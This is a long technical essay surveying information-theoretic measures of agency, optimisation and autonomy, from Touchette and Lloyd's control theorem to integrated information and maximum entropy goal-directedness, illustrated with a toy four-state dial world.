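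The definition of B makes the theorem weaker than its popular summary, that a bit of information adds at most one bit of order. Suppose a hundred four-position dials are set at random, giving 200 bits of entropy, and a hidden coin flip has determined which of two levers resets them all to 0 and which does nothing. Always pulling the left lever removes about 100 bits, because it works half the time. Someone who first learns which lever works, which takes one bit of information, can remove all 200, or about 100 more. The theorem still holds because B is 200 bits, since someone who started out certain that the left lever worked could remove that many without observing anything. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for bits of optimisation, and finds no upper limit on how many a single bit of observation can unlock.

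The theorem is most useful when every available action increases uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's example is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step to r x (1 − x). With r at 3.7825, x varies chaotically, and nearby starting values soon lead to very different sequences. A controller can hold x near 0.7355 by slightly adjusting r whenever x comes close to that value. In a simulation, Touchette and Lloyd switched on such a controller for a hundred steps, and x settled down until they switched it off. Each possible setting of r spreads out nearby values by at least λ bits per step, so a controller that doesn't measure x can only increase the uncertainty. To keep x in place, a controller needs at least λ bits of information per step. Lasting order in this system is therefore good evidence that a controller is taking measurements.

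### Drains, bottle caps and the wrong target

In most other systems, falling entropy is poor evidence of agency. When a pond freezes, its molecules can be arranged in far fewer ways, while the surroundings gain at least as much entropy as the pond loses. A drain takes water from anywhere in a basin to the same pipe. Entropy removal therefore has the influence problem. Subtracting B would deal with both cases, because neither requires observation, and would also give the reset a score of 0.

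Subtracting B doesn't distinguish the regulator from the mis-set regulator, because both still score 2 bits. Such pairs also score the same in Touchette and Lloyd's own theory. In one of their examples, a controller reads a binary digit and flips it if the reading is 1. With a perfect sensor, the digit always ends at 0. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. If it is always wrong, the digit always ends at 1, no uncertainty remains, and the controller again counts as optimal. They had acknowledged in their 2000 paper that limiting entropy is a prerequisite for control but is not enough by itself.

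Bits of optimisation penalise the mis-set regulator because they take preferences into account, but they can also give high scores to inert objects. Daniel Filan's example is a bottle cap. If each water molecule could otherwise be anywhere in a room of 50 cubic metres, the probability that it is in a half-litre bottle is one in 100,000, so keeping it there counts as 16.6 bits. The cap's total score over all the molecules is enormous for anyone who wants the water to stay in the bottle, even though the cap does not move.

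Alex Flint replies that an optimising system moves from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and does so again after a disturbance. The bottle and its cap don't qualify, because if someone takes off the cap and spills the water, nothing brings the water back. A thirsty person with a tap nearby would refill the bottle.

This definition excludes the stopped machine and the die, which have no tendency to return to any position. It includes the mis-set regulator, with 1 as its target. That seems right for judging whether a system is optimising at all, but wrong for judging whether it is doing what someone wanted. The definition also includes a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after every push. Someone could accept the marble as a very simple optimising system, but would then need a further condition for an optimising system to count as an agent.

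Yudkowsky offers one possible condition, which is that talk of optimisation becomes worthwhile when an observer can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to suppose that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" already describes its behaviour completely. The marble fails the test because its path is easy to predict from simple mechanics. However, like unpredictability, the test depends on what the observer knows, and Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to mention people's goals.

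### Adding a goal to entropy

John Wentworth found a way to combine entropy and preferences in a single quantity. It starts from a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it, and turns these numbers into probabilities:

q(y) = 2^u(y) / Z

Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An efficient code for outcomes with these probabilities describes outcome y in −log₂ q(y) = log₂ Z − u(y) bits, so the outcomes someone wants most have the shortest descriptions. Since log₂ Z is constant, a system that maximises its expected utility also minimises the average length of the description of what happens.

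That average length has two parts:

average length = H(Y) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

Here p(y) is the actual probability of each outcome. The divergence D is the number of extra bits the code uses because p differs from q. A system can shorten the description by making outcomes less varied or by making the wanted ones more common.

Suppose that in the four-state world, u is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, for position 0 and 0 for each of the other positions. Then q is 5/8 for position 0 and 1/8 for each of the others.

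| System | Entropy of the outcome | Divergence | Average description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | 2 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Die | 2 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Regulator | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mis-set regulator | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Half-random regulator | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |

Shorter is better, so the regulator ranks first and the mis-set regulator last. The half-random regulator happens to match q exactly, but it does worse than the regulator because its outcomes vary more.

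This order depends on the chosen utility function. The two reliable regulators would swap places for an observer who wanted 1. The numbers of bits are also arbitrary, because doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but lengthens the die's average description from 2.42 to 3.65 bits and shortens the regulator's from 0.68 to 0.16. Wentworth's equivalence explains how reducing entropy relates to pursuing a goal, but it doesn't provide a fixed scale for agency or identify a system's goal.

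It also loosens the connection between order and information. If the dial always started at 1, a blind turn of three steps would shorten the description by 2.32 bits, the largest saving possible in this world. We must therefore fix the starting distribution before we can infer from a saving that a controller has information. When X is uniform, no blind turn saves anything, so the regulator's saving of 1.74 bits shows that it responds to X. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the original theorem from entropy to convex cost functions in general.

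*Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether optimisation could have a universal scale in bits, as information does. It compares what happens when a system acts with a default distribution, which describes what would happen otherwise. A subsequent impossibility result makes such a scale seem unlikely. Suppose that a measure must meet the following conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
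- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it either.
- The score is 0 if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score of a random mixture of two results is the corresponding average of their scores.

The only kind of measure that meets all six conditions is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by a positive scaling factor that may depend on the utilities and the default. Such a measure comes very close to restating expected utility, although the hope was to find something as new and useful as Shannon's entropy.

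This result doesn't apply to bits of optimisation because they don't meet some of the conditions. The die does no better than the default, yet it scores 0.5 bits. More bits can also go with lower expected utility. Suppose that prizes of 0, 90 and 100 euros are equally likely by default. A person who always wins 90 euros scores 0.585 bits, while a person who wins 100 euros three times in five, and otherwise nothing, scores 0.951 bits but averages only 60 euros. *How to measure optimisation power* gives a similar case, in which half of all solutions to a problem are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. One bit of optimisation is enough to find one of these, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01 to the solution's value.

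A defender can reply that the bits are meant to measure how hard an outcome is to achieve, and that hard things aren't always valuable. Getting away with a bank robbery may bring in less than an ordinary job, but it takes more skill. This is a good reason to reject the conditions about expected utility. It also means a system gets credit for difficult things it had little reason to do.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the condition about mixtures instead. It measures the smallest divergence from the default distribution that would achieve at least the expected utility the system achieved, so a system gets no credit for disrupting the world more than its result required. In the four-state world, with a uniform default, the regulator scores 2 bits, the half-random regulator 0.451, and the other three 0. An extension that also counts losses gives the mis-set regulator a negative score. These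 are the most plausible scores of any measure in this section, but they require someone to specify both the goal and the default.

### The dark room

The sum of entropy and divergence also appears in the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living things. An organism can survive in only a small share of the states its body could be in, so what it senses must stay within narrow limits. A fish that sensed dry land as often as water would soon die. The theory holds that if a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket separates an organism from its surroundings, the organism keeps the entropy of its sensations low.

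An organism can't observe this entropy directly, but it can have a model q of what it expects to sense. The surprise of a sensation s is then −log₂ q(s). Average surprise is never lower than the entropy of the sensations, so keeping average surprise low also keeps entropy low. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that an organism could in principle compute, and the theory describes both perception and action as ways of reducing free energy.

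Critics object that the best way to avoid surprise would be to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Sensory entropy would fall almost to zero, but animals explore, play and look for food. Friston and other defenders reply that surprise depends on the kind of creature. A mouse's model leads it to expect regular meals, so hunger in an empty room becomes more and more surprising, and the mouse can reduce its surprise by leaving.

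The reply works, but it relies on the divergence rather than the entropy. The mis-set regulator is effectively in a dark room, since it senses a final position of 1 in every round and so has a sensory entropy of 0. But if its model gave position 0 a probability of 5/8, as in the table above, its average surprise would be 3 bits, the highest of the five systems. In this calculation, expecting 0 plays the same role as preferring 0.

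Defenders can add that an animal's expectations aren't arbitrary, because animals that expected to sit in dark rooms left few descendants. That explains where the goal comes from, and it also means the difference between the mouse and the mis-set regulator is what each needs or was selected for, which the entropy of their sensations doesn't show.

### Balancing a pole

Theories of skilled movement disagree about what becomes less variable as skill increases. In one view, practice turns actions into routines, so an expert's actions vary less. Perceptual control theory holds that an expert keeps the result steady by varying the actions as needed, as a driver does to maintain a constant speed on a hilly road.

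Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2023) compared these predictions in *Skilled motor control of an inverted pendulum implies low entropy of states* by asking 36 people to balance a simulated pole. The pole began hanging down, and participants used two keys to swing it up and keep it upright. After four practice trials, each person spent two minutes on each of eight pole lengths. The shortest poles were the hardest to balance. Participants lost points whenever the pole was more than about 15 degrees from upright or moving too fast.

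Better performance correlated with lower entropy of the pole's states, meaning its angle and speed (rank correlation −0.98), and with higher entropy of the actions given the state, H(A|S) (rank correlation 0.94). Both patterns held at every pole length. Catenacci Volpi and colleagues conclude that skill at this task consists of reliably reaching the same result by flexible means.

The result for states is solid but unsurprising, since a participant could score well only by keeping the pole in a small range of states. The result for actions is harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that skilled participants spent more time near the balance point, where the pole needs frequent small corrections. They also simulated controllers of varying skill. Without noise, the action entropy of the best controllers fell, because they always took the same action in a given state. When the researchers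 added errors to the controllers' observations, action entropy rose with performance, much as it did in people. Some of the variety in skilled participants' actions may therefore come from imperfect perception.

The simulations also suggest a problem with the measurement. The researchers made their controllers less skilled by having them choose at random more often. As with the die, choosing entirely at random gives the highest possible H(A|S). The least skilled controllers should therefore have had the highest action entropy, but in the noisy simulation, estimated action entropy rose with skill (rank correlation 0.91).

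The likely cause is that the researchers divided the pole's states into 200,000 cells, while each trial provided only about 7,000 samples. A poorly controlled pole swings through thousands of cells and visits many of them only once. A cell visited once has only one recorded action, so its estimated action entropy is zero, however randomly the controller chose. The same effect would lower the estimates for unskilled participants and could explain part of the correlation in people.

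Even with perfect measurements, H(A|S) would be the wrong quantity for testing Ashby's kind of variety. Ashby's law requires a regulator to act differently in different situations, which raises H(A). The regulator in the four-state world varies its actions to keep the result constant, but it never acts differently in the same situation, so its H(A|S) is zero. Varied actions are therefore compatible with constrained outcomes, and Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives the information needed to connect them. The experiment's high H(A|S) would be a further kind of variety, which balancing a pole well doesn't seem to require. In an additional simulation, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues built a controller that balanced the pole well with low action entropy.

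## Being determined from within

The regulator in the four-state world keeps the dial at 0, but the disturbances determine every move it makes. Many people would expect an agent's next move to depend at least partly on the agent itself. Researchers who study autonomy have tried to measure that dependence by comparing how well a system's own past and the past of its surroundings predict what it does next.

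### The autonomy measure

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, offer a measure that they call tentative. It combines two ideas: that the surroundings shouldn't settle a system's next state, and that the system itself should. Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state, and E the history of its environment. The conditional entropy H(S′|E) measures how much the environment leaves open. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Biehl's thesis, calls this "non-heteronomy", heteronomy being control by something outside. On its own it has the randomness problem, since a tossed coin scores a full bit. The measure therefore subtracts H(S′|S,E), the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the system's present state:

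autonomy = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E) = I(S′;S|E)

Three systems with one bit each show how this works.

- **A coin** that someone tosses every second. The environment leaves 1 bit open, and knowing the last toss doesn't help to predict the next, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0.
- **A follower** that copies whatever its environment did a moment ago. The environment leaves nothing open, so the score is 0 − 0 = 0.
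- **A clock** that alternates between tick and tock, for an observer who doesn't know which came first. The environment leaves 1 bit open, but the present state settles the next one completely, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

The measure thus excludes noise and mere reaction, but not clocks. A clock with an hour hand scores as highly on it as on predictive information. This score depends on the starting phase being unknown. If an observer knew that the clock had started on a tick, they could predict every later state without looking at it, and the score would be 0.

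So the clock's bit is the observer's uncertainty about how the clock started, which it preserves by running regularly. An object can also preserve such uncertainty by doing nothing. If someone tosses a coin and leaves it under a cup, its present side predicts its next side perfectly, and it scores 1 bit as long as nobody lifts the cup. In a 2009 summary of the research, published under the same title, Bertschinger reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The coin has a memory in this sense, but no one would call it autonomous.

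All five systems in the four-state world score 0 because none of them carries anything over from one round to the next. A controller that ignored the dial's position and turned it by 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps in a repeating cycle, starting at an unknown point in the cycle, would score 2 bits, though it would hit the target in only a quarter of rounds.

That figure applies when E contains only the disturbances. If E also contained the dial's final positions, the rotating controller would score 0. The positions before and after a turn reveal the turn, and each turn determines the next, so an observer could predict the controller from the dial alone. The formula would then attribute to the environment a pattern that the controller had produced. Bertschinger and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They say that their measure works well when a system can't influence its environment at all, and that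 when a system fully controls its environment, one should ignore E and use I(S′;S). If the influence runs both ways, the data don't show which side caused the correlations. For such cases they define a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the system and its environment act on each other.

These formulas are easiest to use when someone can list a system's possible states. In 2010 the neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a related measure for continuous data, such as brain recordings, which uses prediction errors instead of entropies. One statistical model predicts a variable's next value from the past of its surroundings. A second model also uses the variable's own past. The score is a logarithm:

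log (error variance of the first model / error variance of the second)

If the variable's own past doesn't improve the prediction, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. If it reduces the error variance to a quarter, the ratio is 4. When all the influences are linear and the noise follows a normal distribution, half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio equals I(S′;S|E), so a ratio of 4 corresponds to 1 bit.

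Random noise scores 0 here too, and regular motion again scores highly. A pendulum is almost perfectly predictable from its own past, so the second model's errors come mainly from the measurements, and filming the pendulum with a better camera would raise its score.

### Kinds of individual

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) use the same quantities for a different purpose, to identify individuals in biology without relying on membranes, replication or other features that only some living things have. They suggest that visitors to another planet should be able to find its individuals with very little prior knowledge of life there. They define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. Individuality in this sense comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others, as an ant colony contains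 ants.

They distinguish three kinds:

- **Organismal individuality**, I(S′;S), is the information that a system's present state gives about its next state.
- **Colonial individuality**, I(S′;S|E), is the part of this relationship that remains once the environment's state is known. It is the autonomy measure with a history of one step. Krakauer and colleagues associate it with microbes that depend on continual exchange with their surroundings.
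- **Environmentally determined individuality**, I(S′;E|S), is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's state. Their example is a vortex that temperature differences produce in a fluid.

The table applies these definitions to five one-bit systems. Each button press toggles the push-button lamp between on and off, and someone presses the button at random in half of all time steps.

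| System | Organismal | Colonial | Environmentally determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower, random surroundings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower, alternating surroundings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Push-button lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither the lamp's current state nor the button alone gives any information about the lamp's next state, but together they determine it. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, calls such cases complementary. Krakauer and colleagues separate this complementary information from the information that only the system provides, the information that only the environment provides, and the shared information that either would provide alone. Organismal individuality is the system's unique information plus the shared information, while colonial individuality is the system's unique information plus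 the complementary information. Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the four parts in general, but each system in the table except the coin has exactly one bit, all of one type.

The organismal measure scores the follower in alternating surroundings as highly as the clock, even though the follower alternates because its surroundings do. Krakauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of two binary units, one representing the system and the other its environment. When the environment had a memory and strongly influenced the system, organismal individuality was high and the other two scores were low. They interpret this as the system adapting to its environment and internalising information that had previously flowed in from outside. That may well describe an organism, but the follower has internalised nothing. If its surroundings began to change at random, it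 would follow them just as closely and its organismal score would drop to 0.

In the four-state world, the environmentally determined score equals actual plasticity, so each reliable regulator scores 2 bits. Abel and colleagues count this responsiveness towards agency, whereas here it indicates that the surroundings are in control, and the formula doesn't show which view is right.

*Hybrid Life* (2022) summarises the organismal approach as "the more self-predictability, the more agency", which goes further than a claim about individuality. A clock plausibly persists as an individual, but it is much less plausible that it acts. Barandiaran and colleagues treat being an individual as only one of the conditions for agency. Without a penalty for size, these measures can't even establish where an individual ends, because including more of the surroundings never lowers the organismal or colonial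 score.

### Integrated information

Two clocks standing side by side have an autonomy of 2 bits if someone treats them as one system, though neither affects the other. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain consciousness, offers a way to exclude such pairs. It measures how much a system would lose if someone cut it in two. The calculation has four main steps:

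1. Put the system into each of its possible states and record the probabilities of what follows.
2. For each group of elements, work out how its present state constrains the system's past and future states.
3. Cut the group's connections wherever this does the least damage. The difference that this makes to the constraints is the group's integrated information, φ.
4. Find the least damaging cut through the whole system. The difference that it makes to the entire set of constraints is the system's integrated information, Φ.

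A cut between the two clocks changes nothing, so Φ is 0. It is also 0 for any network in which signals travel in only one direction, since the later parts have no effect on the earlier ones. But some clocks have a Φ above 0. Suppose one binary unit copies another, and the second takes the opposite value of the first. Together they cycle through four states in a fixed order, and cutting either connection would destroy information.

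The rules for the five systems in the four-state world don't determine their Φ, because they don't specify what is inside each system. A regulator built as a simple table of positions and turns would score 0, but one that followed the same rule and contained feedback loops could score higher.

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018) adapt Φ to measure agency. They want to capture how an agent modulates its coupling with its surroundings without first drawing a fixed boundary around the agent. Their model has three noisy binary units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment influences the sensor, which influences the motor, which influences the environment. The motor also influences the sensor, so the agent can affect its own input.

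When this connection was strong, the sensor and motor together had a higher Φ than the whole system, and were practically blind to the environment. When it was weak, the whole system had the higher Φ, and no separate agent stood out. At a strength of about 1.1, the more integrated unit switched back and forth as the state of the system changed. Aguilera and colleagues regard this switching as a sign of agency. Let Δ be the Φ of sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole system. Their measure is

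agency = average of |Δ| − |average of Δ|

If Δ is always 0.1, the score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If it is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the score is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. Aguilera and colleagues calculate Φ as the effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another, like moving piles of earth, so these numbers are not in bits.

They then gave the agent the task of spending as much time as possible in the light. Its world consisted of two squares, one light and one dark, and at each step the light had a 1 in 32 chance of changing sides. For each of 36 strengths of the connections between agent and world, they evolved a population of 100 agents over 5,000 generations. At most strengths, most of the 20 best agents had an agency score of 0. The main exception was a strength of about 1, where most scored above 0. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task was possible there but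 not easy, so the agents had to filter noise from their input. They also accept that an agent usually doesn't need a positive score to do as well as possible.

The measure detects that the boundary moves, but not whether the agent caused the move. The units are noisy, so chance could produce some of the switching. The measure is also 0 for a system whose sensor and motor are always more integrated than the whole, even though such a system is the clearest individual in the model.

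In *The integrated information theory of agency*, Desmond and Huneman (2022) argue more generally that it is more straightforward to interpret measures of integration as measures of agency than of consciousness. They describe agency and consciousness as "duals" in many respects, though not all. One advantage of this interpretation is that no one has to show that a system with a high Φ has experiences.

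A well-known objection to the original theory also applies to this version. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that simple arrangements of logic gates can have an enormous Φ. One example is a flat square grid in which each gate exchanges signals with its neighbours. Cutting a grid of 100 by 100 gates into equal halves severs at least 100 connections, and cutting a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 severs at least 1,000. If the connections carry information that the halves can't supply alone, and if the theory disregards very lopsided cuts, Φ can grow without limit as the grid does. Under the theory, a large enough grid would therefore be more conscious than a human being, even if it did nothing useful.

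Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. He replied that intuitions about unfamiliar systems are a poor guide, and that grid-like circuits in the brain may produce our experience of space, as when someone looks at a blank wall. This is hard to refute because nobody can check whether a grid experiences anything. The reply is much weaker if Φ is supposed to measure agency, because anyone can observe that an isolated grid doesn't influence its surroundings or pursue anything in them. Integration could still be one requirement for agency, but a very high Φ wouldn't show that a system was a very capable agent.

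### The same behaviour from different networks

If Φ depends on what is inside a system, two systems can behave alike and still have different scores. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021), Albantakis, who has helped develop integrated information theory, compared many of the proposed measures on simulated agents that solved the same task in different ways.

Each agent had to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. Its "brain" was a small network of binary units that followed fixed, deterministic rules, with up to four hidden units between its sensors and its three motors. Both the connections and the rules evolved. In the easiest condition, the two turn symbols always had the same meaning. In the second, their meaning changed at random between trials, so an agent had to find out which was which and remember it. The third used four symbols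 with random meanings. Albantakis ran 50 independent simulations of evolution in each condition and took one agent from the last generation of each. All 50 agents in the easiest condition could complete every path, compared with 31 in the second and 16 in the third, including two that did so without reading the turn symbols.

The comparison covered these 97 successful agents. With the last four sensor readings as the environment's history, Bertschinger and colleagues' autonomy measure was close to 0 in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the others. It varied little between agents in the same condition, even when their networks were very different. The measure therefore seemed to depend more on the demands of the task than on anything particular to the agent.

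Albantakis thinks that this bit is probably the remembered meaning of the symbols. If so, it came from the environment, and a history that reached back to when the agent learned it would reduce the score to 0. With a long enough history, the measure might capture only random noise within the system, which is a problem for a measure designed to exclude noise. It does exclude new noise, but if a system tosses an internal coin once and remembers the result, that result counts as autonomy indefinitely, while everything the system has learned from experience eventually stops counting. Albantakis argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and shouldn't be discounted altogether.

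The measures disagreed in several other ways:

- The causal version of the autonomy measure, which Albantakis calculated by setting the networks to all their possible states, varied substantially between agents in the same condition. Its correlation with the version based on observed behaviour was 0.70.
- Φ was 0 for every network without loops between different units. Networks with and without such loops evolved in all three conditions, so an agent could complete every path with a Φ of 0.
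- Φ showed no clear correlation with informational closure, which is high when little new information flows into a system from outside.
- Albantakis also traced the direct causes of each motor action and calculated how much the hidden units contributed, as opposed to the sensors. This share didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. In one network from the easiest condition, the hidden units contributed a large share, but Φ was 0 and causal autonomy was low.

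In *Autonomy: What is it?*, Boden (2008) warned readers not to expect attempts to clarify autonomy to be equivalent, or even consistent with one another. Albantakis groups the measures under three headings: whether a system determines its own states, whether it is a unit separate from its surroundings, and whether its actions have internal causes. The results support treating these as separate properties, but they can't establish which one is autonomy because there was no independent standard for how autonomous each network was.

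Albantakis favours the causal measures, and accepts that this makes autonomy depend on how a system does something as well as on what it does. Someone who thinks of agency as a capacity to act effectively might reject this, since all 97 agents completed the same paths. If an action must come from within the agent, there is a reason to look at the network, but that doesn't show that feedback loops make the difference.

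### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also argue that behaviour isn't enough. A good poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a thermostat may behave as if it had a purpose. They propose that an agent must be able to change how it responds as a result of its own activity, which would rule out an ordinary clock. Their preprint divides systems into three classes, where I is the input, R the response and ε random error:

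- **Class I, reactive:** R = αI + ε. The system may amplify or weaken its input, but α never depends on the input, and the system has no memory.
- **Class II, with memory:** R = T(I) + ε. The system transforms its input by a fixed rule T, which can make use of an internal state that past inputs have changed.
- **Class III, self-modifying:** Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ) + εₜ, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). After each response, a further rule G updates the rule T.

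Kagan and colleagues simulated one example of each class. The reactive system was a switch that alternated between two fixed levels of amplification. The system with memory was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The self-modifying system was an adaptive memristor, which also adjusted its own sensitivity according to its average recent activity. When they fed in a wave whose frequency rose slowly from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive memristor became markedly more sensitive, while the ordinary memristor's sensitivity stayed constant after an initial adjustment. Plotting output against input gave two fixed lines for the switch, a fixed loop for the ordinary memristor, and a loop that gradually shifted for the adaptive one.

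The tests distinguish these three devices, but the classes are less clear than the graphs. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control means switching fully on or off. Their simulated thermostat doesn't resolve this, because it switches on a timer regardless of its input. A real thermostat switches in response to the temperature, which the formula for Class I doesn't allow.

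The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what counts as a rule. Suppose a controller in the four-state world starts as the regulator but adds one more step to its rule after every turn, so that the dial comes to rest at 0, then 1, then 2, then 3. Its own activity changes its rule, which suggests Class III. But one could equally say that it always follows the same rule, which is to bring the dial to the number on a counter in its memory and then increase the counter by one. That would put it in Class II. Recurrent neural networks, which Kagan and colleagues list in Class III, are ambiguous in the same way. After training, such a network can keep its connections fixed while its internal state changes, which fits their description of Class II.

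Kagan and colleagues offer membership of Class III only as a necessary condition for agency. The controller with the counter shows why membership couldn't be sufficient. Even if the controller belongs to Class III, it changes its rule whether or not the last turn succeeded, and it reaches the wanted outcome no more often than the die. The original five systems have no memory, so none of them meets the condition. A mis-set regulator that corrected its rule after missing the target would meet it, but so would one that abandoned a rule that was already working.

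## Predicting behaviour from a goal

Measures of autonomy don't include a goal, so they can't show whether a system achieves anything. Another approach ignores the mechanism and starts by assuming a goal. If assuming that a system wants the dial at 0 makes it easier to predict how it will turn the dial, the improvement in bits can serve as a measure of its agency.

### The intentional stance

This approach goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, he holds that people treat the weather as a physical process, a computer as an object designed for certain functions, and an organism, or sometimes even a thermostat, as a rational being with goals and relevant beliefs. Dennett calls this last attitude the intentional stance and justifies it by its success at prediction. A chess player who assumes that her opponent wants to win can often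 predict the next move, while a full description of the opponent's brain would not help her.

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it reliably predicts a great deal of what it does. His position lies between the view that having a belief is an objective internal fact, like having a virus, and the view that it is more a matter of interpretation, like having style or talent. Some predictions are better than others, which suggests that agency comes in degrees. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post about Dennett's essay, recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems "are agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one.

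### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

To test a goal by its predictions, one has to know what a system with that goal would do. It would be too strict to expect the best possible action every time, since a clumsy mouse may still want cheese. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore allow for every level of skill. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes four steps:

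1. Choose a utility function for the system.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it with the most random actions, meaning the highest H(A|X).
3. Work out how well each of these policies predicts the system. The test is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the system's actual actions.
4. Take the best predictor, and subtract the result for a guess that gives every action the same probability.

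In a formula,

MEG = max E[log₂ m(A|X) − log₂ (1/n)], taken over all policies m from step 2

Here n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the system's own behaviour. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are in nats.)

The policies in step 2 are as uncommitted as possible because a more specific policy would include assumptions that the goal doesn't justify, such as a habit of turning left. For a single decision they all have the form

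m(a|x) = 2^(β u(x,a)) / Σ 2^(β u(x,a′))

where u(x,a) is the expected utility of action a in state x, and the sum runs over all actions a′. The number β represents skill. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. A negative β describes a policy that avoids the goal.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes to the correct side 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives the correct side a probability of 80%. This leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each choice, compared with 1 bit for a blind guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit.

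Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often fix β in advance. Doubling all the utilities then makes the predictions sharper, even though it doesn't change what the mouse wants. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log-probability in step 3 would rise from −0.13 to −0.018 nats. MEG stays the same because β isn't fixed, and halving it cancels out the doubling.

### Scores in the four-state world

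For the goal Y = 0, the utility is 1 if the dial stops at 0 and 0 otherwise. If a system succeeds in a share s of rounds, the policy that best predicts it makes the correct turn with probability s and each of the other three turns with probability (1 − s)/3. The half-random regulator behaves exactly like this policy with s = 5/8. Its turns have 1.549 bits of uncertainty instead of 2, so it scores 0.451. The last two columns of the table use whichever goal of the stated kind best predicts the system.

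| System | Goal Y = 0 | Goal Y = 1 | Best goal about Y | Best goal about X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Die | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator | 2 | 0.415 | 2 | 2 |
| Mis-set regulator | 0.415 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half-random regulator | 0.451 | 0.070 | 0.451 | 0.451 |

The mis-set regulator scores 0.415 bits for Y = 0 even though it never reaches that outcome. Never reaching 0 rules out one of the four turns in every round, and guessing among three turns instead of four improves the prediction by log₂ (4/3), or 0.415 bits. MacDermott and colleagues count avoidance deliberately because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They mention an alternative that gives worse-than-random systems a negative score, which would be −0.415 here. If β couldn't be negative, the score would be 0.

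MEG solves the randomness problem. The die scores 0 in every column, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that completely random choice scores 0 for any goal. Unlike plasticity, MEG also gives the regulator a high score when its surroundings are predictable. The regulator would still score 2 bits if the disturbances followed a fixed cycle.

In this example, the best MEG score for goals about Y alone is 2 − H(Y), the entropy the system removes from the dial. Unlike entropy removal, MEG can distinguish the regulator from the mis-set regulator once someone specifies the goal.

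The influence problem is only partly solved. If each system also controls a lamp with four colours, the regulator still scores 2 bits for Y = 0, whatever it does with the lamp. But a system that always made the lamp red would also score 2 bits if someone chose that as the goal. A prisoner who scratches random letters on his wall scores 0 bits. One who always scratches the same ten letters scores 47 bits for the goal of writing them, while a judge who always reaches the verdict she wants scores only 1 bit.

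### Theorems and a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot influence. They also prove that if a system can affect a later event only through an earlier one, its best score for the earlier event is at least as high as its best score for the later one. For example, if a bell rings whenever the dial stops at 0 or 1, the regulator scores 2 bits for the position of the dial but only 1 bit for the goal of ringing the bell, because two of the four turns would ring it. An observer may therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the final result.

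One test of MEG used a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares between them. At each step there was a 30% chance that wind would push it one square further up than intended. The goal was worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

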